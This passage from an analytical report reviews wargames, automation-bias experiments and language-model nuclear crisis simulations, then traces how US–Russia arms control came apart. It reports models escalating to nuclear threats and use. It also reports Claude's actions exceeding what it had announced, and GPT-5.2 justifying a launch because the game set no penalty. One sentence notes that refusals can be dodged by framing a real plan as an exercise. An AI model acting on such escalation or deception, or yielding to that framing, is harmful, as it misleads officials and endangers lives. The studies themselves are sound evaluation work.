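| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | (as above) | 0% |

About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in 500. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because those percentages represent only about six teams and three teams respectively.

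The cyber weapon seems to have made an attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces look feasible. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on nuclear command. Nineteen combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Some teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans. Players tended to trust their own weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, although the briefings described both in nearly identical, uncertain terms. Loss's worry about a "good enough" capability depends on this kind of overconfidence.

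Players who had only the weakness often said it made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. Their caution is reassuring about the risk of a first strike, but a government that doubts its nuclear weapons may also be easier to coerce. Having both the weapon and the weakness discouraged cyberattacks in the first crisis, when teams with both used the weapon about half as often as teams with only the weapon. In the second crisis, almost all the teams with both used it.

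Many teams responded to the cyber weakness by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or automating the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. The evidence, mostly written plans and players' comments, shows that people will consider such steps, but not how much more often they do so because of a cyber weakness.

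The main threat to the study's validity is its unrealistically effective cyber weapon. Schneider and colleagues designed it that way deliberately, and say a real one could work this well only against a highly centralised command system with little backup. Schneider (2026) has since argued that centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Spreading command over more nodes and links would make an attacker less sure of success. The teams also had no live opponent, so none had to deal with a neighbour that discovered the cyberattack and responded.

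### Trusting a machine's advice

Researchers have studied automation bias with a task that has a right answer and is simpler than the cyber wargame, which did not involve AI advisers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

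Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits.

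The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that reached about 0.9, so the 16 per cent figure depends on relatively few people. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because following advice is often sensible. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. Those who got all five right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

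In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds analysed, and the public in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while the public switched equally often for both.

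This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, so they had less reason to defer to anyone. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and had more experience with AI. They were volunteers at the start of their careers, not the senior officers who would assess a missile warning.

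Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct AI advice, in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably far too high. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say the comparison covers cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds matches *all* the easier rounds with AI advice. If the comparison includes all of those rounds, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The figure therefore cannot show that people under-trust AI more than they over-trust it.

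Neither experiment tested the error that might matter most in early warning, which is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, or the effect of working with a reliable system for years. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the concern that officers would check alarms less carefully if false alarms became rare, but it does not establish whether that would cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms.

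### Threats backed by an automated launch system

A leader might also deliberately hand control to a computer to make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the person making it would probably die in that war, but fear of death would not stop a computer from launching.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compared responses to automated and human-controlled nuclear threats in two samples of the British public and among 117 members of the British parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read an ambiguous threat, then an explicit nuclear one. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected NATO missiles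 or aircraft. The MPs read both versions, in random order.

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
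| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The 2023 wording emphasised that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this emphasis in 2024, and the effect on support for defying Russia became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

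The MPs' answers are the most relevant to governments and the hardest to interpret. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia, although they did not think it made nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain about what an automated system would do, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The result could also be partly chance, since the 9-point difference amounts to only about ten MPs.

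The benefit to a leader of giving up control is therefore uncertain. A leader may be able to get much of it without automation, because explicit threats also worked better than ambiguous ones when Putin kept the decision. Automation's share of the MPs' total shift from the ambiguous threat depended on the measure. It was about a third on a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Russia, and about two-thirds on a simpler measure of whether they supported defiance.

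The risk is much clearer, because the system in the scenario would turn a single false alarm about NATO aircraft into a nuclear attack. The leader would also need the rival to believe that the system was switched on. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this, but a real government would struggle to prove it, just as it would struggle to prove human control. The experiment therefore did not test a threat that might be a bluff, which is the main reason the results may not apply to a real crisis.

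### Playing against a rival with AI

Few wargames have put players against a rival that uses AI in its command system. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two games from early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players' state had to protect an ally from a nuclear-armed rival. Some players, chosen at random, received an estimate of how much the rival used AI in its armed forces and government, while the others knew only that it used AI. Over three rounds, all players chose responses from a list and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

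The two groups' ratings of nuclear risk did not differ clearly. But after the rival launched large conventional strikes, the players who did not know its AI capabilities chose stronger conventional responses. They argued that a decisive blow would stop the crisis from getting worse. In the first round, 60 per cent of their choices had been medium-strength moves to test the rival, compared with 36 per cent in the other group.

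In the first round, both groups chose a similar mix of diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, which CSIS treats as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and the game tested whether knowing about it mattered. Each group also had only about 15 players, so the game had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, such as 25 per cent of one group choosing an option and 75 per cent of the other. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their answers were not fully independent.

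The finding about conventional force is more useful, though it needs repeating with more people. If ignorance about a rival's AI leads to heavier strikes, governments have a reason to tell each other where they use AI. Heavier strikes could hit networks that also serve nuclear forces. Players who knew the rival's capabilities tended to target its decision-making systems to slow it down, which is also dangerous, though they worried about provoking escalation.

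Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a more recent game in autumn 2025, in which congressional staff and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by Joshua Keating (2026), a journalist who took part, describes the game. It illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis escalate out of control. But the script supplied that scenario, so it shows what the designers feared, not what AI made the players do. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* describes another exercise, by the Institute for Security and Technology, on AI in nuclear command, but says it was not specifically experimental.

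None of these games tested a large AI lead. CSIS lists rivals with no AI and rivals with more AI as cases for future research. A useful experiment would give some teams a rival with equal AI and others a rival years ahead, then compare how many teams in each group raised their alert posture, delegated launch authority or attacked first.

### Whether AI or the crisis drives escalation

The severity of the crisis seems to matter more than the technology for most decisions. In the cyber wargame, 33 per cent of teams put nuclear forces on alert in the first, milder crisis and 81 per cent did in the second. Having the cyber weapon raised the share in the first crisis by only about 12 percentage points. The comparison between crises is imperfect because every team played the milder one first. The CSIS games cannot separate the effects of severity and technology, since the rival escalated in every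 round whatever the players did.

By contrast, teams used nuclear weapons only in the severe crisis and only when they had the cyber weapon, so both conditions may have been necessary. A technology could therefore look harmless in mild crises and still be dangerous in a severe one.

### From players to heads of government

Sir Michael Quinlan, a British defence official quoted in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, pointed out that there are no data after 1945 on how events might run once nuclear weapons are used. Wargames partly fill this gap, but players know that nobody will die. This could make them more reckless than a real leader, or more restrained if they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. Nobody knows the size or direction of this bias, so the fact that 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis does not show how likely governments would be to use them.

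Differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy, because no group faces real stakes. They could still mislead if real stakes change how people respond to the technology. For example, a president might be much less willing than a player to risk losing a city by relying on a cyber weapon that had never been used.

Ordinary people are also an uncertain substitute for leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public almost always responded in the same direction, but other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions. Schwartz and Horowitz also found a gap, with a majority of the public thinking Russia would probably carry out its explicit threat and MPs putting the chance at about 40 per cent.

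Wargame teams may restrain their leaders more than real advisers can. One player in the cyber wargame reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, but a US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The teams also had about three hours for both crises, while a president who receives a missile warning may have only a few minutes.

Estimating how often people make rare decisions would take far more games than anyone has run. None of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.6 per cent. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but they are not a reliable substitute for people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a US–China wargame in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security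 experts.

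## Simulated crises played by language models

Researchers simulate a nuclear crisis by telling a language model that it leads a state or advises its leader, and describing the crisis and the rival's moves. The model picks an action from a list that usually runs from concessions to nuclear war. In longer simulations, a program works out the result and prompts the model for its next move. No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the results are mainly relevant to what might happen if governments used models as advisers or planners.

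### The first simulations

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes its 14-day simulations, in which language models played eight invented states. Each simulation began in calm, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. The models chose from 27 actions, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) also reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons.

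In each game, one model played all eight states, as Discover Magazine's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack* explains. Every state therefore had the same tendencies, so even a slight tendency to answer force with more force could spread through the whole game. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, were also much weaker than today's.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran the US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The models' choices also shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues note, so it cannot show whether models are also more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons. But it did compare models with people, unlike the main studies of 2026, which use newer models, set different models against each other, and test whether the answers depend on the wording,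 the country or the language.

### Three models in 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. The two fictional states resembled the early Cold War superpowers. One had 1,944 warheads but weaker conventional forces, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

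Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, and then chose both an action to announce and an action to take. The two could differ, which let Payne measure how often a model did what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time and learned of the rival's choices afterwards. Models chose from 30 actions, including eight kinds of concession and ten nuclear steps. They saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers for their severity.

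| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

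Claude's actions usually matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but at the higher nuclear steps they went further 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Gemini was erratic at every level.

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher on Payne's scale in 95 per cent of games, a figure that many news reports repeated. The share of games with a nuclear strike could be lower, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike, and a game could count even if a side only made the threat. King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats.

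The all-out wars should also be interpreted with caution, because the models did not choose all of them. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because this rule replaced a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that they could only make a crisis worse.

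Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than that of the other two models. It reached limited nuclear use or higher in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different and often more alarming stories. In one, Payne told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". A contest over minerals is better evidence for the effect of deadlines, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even though the state's survival was not at stake. Its stated reason was that it was behind and had no later turn in which to recover, but it played that scenario only twice.

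No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Models did sometimes become less aggressive. After a nuclear-level action, the rival moved to a lower step 25 per cent of the time. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but that conclusion also depends on how often rivals stepped down without a nuclear threat.

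### Why the models escalated

Payne's rules gave territory to the side that took the more aggressive action, and gave it more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. Any player trying to win would avoid concessions, so the absence of concessions may reflect the rules more than the models.

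The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the models acted differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of how much goals matter. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and also when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

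They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a list, and this difference might explain some of the restraint. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, separately varying the goal and whether players must choose from a list.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models are trained on. Public writing on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and voice their doubts in private. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, because an instruction to win could bring out tendencies that a model acquired from such texts.

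### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark consists of separate questions rather than a game. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about escalation and 25 each are about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They varied the acting country and added sentences to the text, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

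In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model can recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. There is no correct answer, so the main score is the share of answers that choose either nuclear option. Choosing at random would give 40 per cent. The lowest and highest scores both came from Chinese models, 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE and 23 per cent for Zhipu AI's GLM. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

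A model's answers on escalation do not predict its answers on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM rejected 72 per cent and Gemini 69 per cent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 accepted more than half. These differences would matter to a government that used a model to assess treaty proposals.

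The format probably exaggerates how often the models rejected cooperation, because the arms-control questions offered only two options, to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues also let the models choose "None of the above". The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of its responses. But each prompt on this question included an added opinion, typically an official's warning that a weapon would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the results don't show how the models would have answered without one.

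The escalation answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts overall, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, so an official who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one.

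Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier foreign-policy benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. That benchmark covered a wider range of decisions, so a model's apparent bias for or against a country may not carry over to other kinds of question.

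Jensen and colleagues also tested the models under added pressure by telling them that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was under discussion. This raised the rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no clear effect on the other five models.

### One model, very different results

Wording had a much larger effect in another experiment. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make a single decision in a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state that expected help winning against a rival that could not retaliate. When the state was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs.

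Touchent then kept the English prompt and told the model which language to write its analysis in. The launch rate was 93 per cent when the model wrote in English and 37 per cent when it wrote in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. The English result is just as striking, because the rate had been 40 per cent with the same English prompt and no instruction to write all the analysis in English.

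Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of the language. These five included GPT-5.2, which was also tested in Payne's games and the benchmark.

| Test | Can the rival retaliate? | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Yes | 17% of games, at most |
| Payne, with a deadline | Yes | 100% of games, at most |
| Touchent's board game | No | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
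| Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions | Depends on the scenario | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's games give a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, so their rates of nuclear use should be higher than the benchmark's. The number of chances cannot explain the gap between the board game and the benchmark, because each asks for a single decision. That gap is more likely due to the board game's goal of winning and its lack of a penalty for a launch. In one run, GPT-5.2 justified launching partly by noting that the game set no penalty for it. The model read the rules correctly, but its reasoning in the game is weak evidence of the advice it would give about a real country.

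Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. A model that recommends launches in a game might therefore refuse to help with a real launch. But an official could avoid a refusal by describing a real plan as an exercise.

### Simulations as an argument for more nuclear weapons

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has used language model simulations to support a change in US nuclear policy. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, started from an exercise in which 15 people played out a war over Taiwan. They gave data from the exercise to GPT-5.1, along with their own theory of how a limited nuclear war would unfold, and had it play both sides 100 times in each version of the scenario.

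| Outcome | Starting case | More US nuclear weapons in the region | US uses nuclear weapons early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US victory | 21% | 35% | About 25% |
| All-out nuclear exchange, or "catastrophic escalation" in the starting case | 2% | Not stated in the text | 13.7% |
| Chinese first use of nuclear weapons | 15% | About 10% | Not applicable |

Keay and Peters recommend that the US have a larger and more varied force of shorter-range nuclear weapons and plan for their first use. They argue that the larger force deterred Chinese nuclear use, but such use fell only from 15 to 10 per cent of runs, which could easily be chance. The rise in US victories is less likely to be chance. First use produced about four more US victories per 100 runs but about 12 more all-out exchanges, so the runs give little support for it.

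A bigger problem is that the prompt gave GPT-5.1 the theory that the runs were supposed to test. If the theory holds that more regional nuclear weapons give the United States an advantage, a model that follows its instructions will tend to write wars in which those weapons help the United States. As League and Dawson point out, repeating a simulation with one model makes the result more precise without removing the model's bias. Keay and Peters could test whether the prompt is producing the outcomes by giving the same model a theory in which such weapons provoke China and seeing whether the outcomes reverse.

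The runs can still help planners find sequences of events they had not considered, such as a Chinese strike on Guam that the United States answers without nuclear weapons. Planners would have to judge from other evidence whether such a sequence is likely. They cannot use the percentages to estimate how often a real war would end in a US victory.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would make decisions in a nuclear crisis. All nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions. The simulations therefore do not predict how often states would use nuclear weapons, but they could reveal faults in a model that helps officials prepare options.

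The harm a faulty AI adviser does also depends on how often people follow it. If a model recommended a needless nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises, and officials who would not otherwise have made one agreed a fifth of the time, the model would cause needless threats in 4 per cent of crises. People changed their answers on AI advice about a fifth of the time in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, but senior officials might be much more or less willing to do so in decisions about nuclear war.

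GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is the most practical lesson from these studies. Someone who tested it only in crises without deadlines would have judged it restrained, but a missile warning always comes with a deadline. A government would have to test its AI adviser under the time limits, instructions and language it planned to use, and repeat the tests after every model update.

Such tests can show that an adviser is inconsistent, but not that its advice is good, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other that could be used for comparison. Past crises are a poor substitute because models may have memorised them. For example, in League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

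Comparing models with people is more practical, though experts also disagree with one another. Researchers could put models through the cyber wargame that 115 human teams have already played, with the same briefings and choices. They could then give some new human teams a model's advice and see whether those teams used nuclear weapons more often than teams without it.

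## The treaty record: how nuclear arms control came apart

Arms control works before the crises that wargames and simulations depict. It limits the weapons that governments have to fear and lets each side check the other's numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union began building such a system in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, when New START ended on 5 February 2026, US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons were left without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

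The early negotiators limited defences as well as missiles, because a state that faces a better defence needs more missiles to get through it. Later treaties banned a class of shorter-range missiles and cut long-range forces. Inspections and data exchanges let military planners work with real numbers instead of worst-case guesses.

### How New START worked

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use, which prevented either side from keeping a large spare force for rapid expansion. The warhead limit was 74 per cent below the 6,000 allowed under the 1991 START I treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

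A bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead because neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that each side has about 1,800 deployed warheads, which is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases.

Verification of a new Russian missile began at the factory. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left the plant at Votkinsk, and again when it arrived at its destination. The missile carried a unique identifier, and American satellites could watch for it on the way. Once it was in service, American inspectors could visit its base at short notice, pick one missile and count the warheads on it. Russia could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

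Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. By February 2018, the two had completed 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association. Both had therefore used their full inspection quota for seven years, and together they had sent almost six notifications a day.

Ten inspections a year could make cheating risky even in a force of several hundred missiles. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors choosing ten missiles a year at random would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 96 per cent chance within three years. If only one missile in a hundred had carried extra warheads, the chance would have been about 10 per cent a year, but cheating on that scale would hardly have changed the military balance.

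The treaty had large gaps. It did not limit warheads in storage, Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons or American missile defences.

### From suspended inspections to no limits

New START inspections stopped in 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause them because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused, complaining that American travel restrictions denied its inspectors equal access. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, his conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same.

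Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. The US State Department found no large-scale Russian breach, but reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. American officials based this judgement on satellites and other intelligence methods. On-site inspectors might have settled the question by opening a few missiles.

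Experts disagree about how much the treaty was still worth at that point. Some called it a "zombie", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, while Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argued that it kept political and practical value because both sides still respected the limits. But both countries might have stayed near 1,550 warheads for a few years without the treaty, because they had planned their new weapons around its limits and adding warheads would have taken time and money.

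In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Trump said he wanted a "modernized" treaty instead, and one of his officials complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and did nothing about China's build-up. After the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

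The expiry also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the satellites and other systems the other used to monitor the treaty, and left both free to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double, though it thinks a full expansion highly unlikely. American crews could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but this would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a race to add warheads.

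### Five losses and what survives

New START was the last in a series of losses.

| Agreement | What happened | Stated reason | Main counter-charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972, which limited missile defences | US left in June 2002 | The US needed defences against "rogue states" and terrorists | Russia called this a mistake and later cited it to justify new weapons that could evade defences |
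| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | US left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile | Russia denied this and said US missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992, which allowed unarmed observation flights | US left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021 | US: Russia restricted flights over some areas. Russia: US allies might pass their images to Washington | Russia said the US had restricted flights too. The US said Russia's violations had caused the problem |
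| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996, which has never entered into force | Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but remains a signatory | To match the US, which signed the treaty but never ratified it | The US said Russia was undermining confidence in the test ban |
| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | Russia: US support for Ukraine. US: the treaty was too narrow | The US called the suspension legally invalid. Russia said the US had ignored its offer to keep the limits |

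The stated reasons for leaving a treaty are not always complete. When the United States left the INF Treaty, American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

The end of one treaty did not always lead to the end of another. The Soviet Union had said that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START I, but when the United States withdrew, Russia stayed in START I and later negotiated further cuts.

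Several agreements survive. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 members. The United States and Russia have agreements from 1988 and 1989 to notify each other of missile launches and major nuclear exercises, and the U.S. State Department (2023) said it was still sending those notices after Russia suspended New START. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional interceptors. Officials from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) also meet occasionally to discuss their nuclear policies.

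### The failed review conference of 2026

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years. The review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document.

The immediate cause of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's failure was a dispute about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that a passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities was no longer in the draft. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, also report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The last draft dropped the first draft's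 call for Russia and the United States to start negotiating a successor to New START. So the five could still cooperate, at least to avoid new obligations.

Early drafts also called for human control over nuclear weapons, and several states wanted stronger wording on AI in nuclear command. Russia objected that the human-control wording was unnecessary. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) says the final draft left that wording out and kept only a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

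*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) concludes that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The evidence for this is thin. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control in 2022, and a single objection can remove a sentence from a consensus document.

Meanwhile, arsenals were growing. In March President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence", which extends nuclear cooperation to eight European partners. China tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in July, its third such test since the 1980s. Sethi and Samudra estimate that China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023, although SIPRI's newer estimate for 2025 is only 20.

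### Site visits and the Shenzhen declaration

*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. One purpose would be to address American allegations of Chinese nuclear testing. A source told CNN that the two sides had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had first raised the idea of visits. Senior Chinese officials denied making such a proposal, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

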